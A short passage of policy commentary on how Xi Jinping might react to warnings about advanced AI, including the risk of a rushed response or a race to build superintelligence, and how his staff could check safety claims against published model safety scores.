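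Xi could also take the warnings seriously and respond badly. If alarmed, he might order drastic measures on the advice of one impressive scientist, as happened with the one-child policy. Or he might accept that superintelligence is near and conclude that China must build it first. An adviser who convinced him that AI is powerful but not that it is hard to control could leave the world less safe than if Xi had ignored the issue.

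Xi's staff can partly check what a company or ministry claims about AI safety against public evidence, such as the safety scores that Concordia AI publishes in Chinese and English for 47 advanced models. Foreign leaders can contradict Xi without risking their careers, but he has good reason to discount what a rival tells him about AI.
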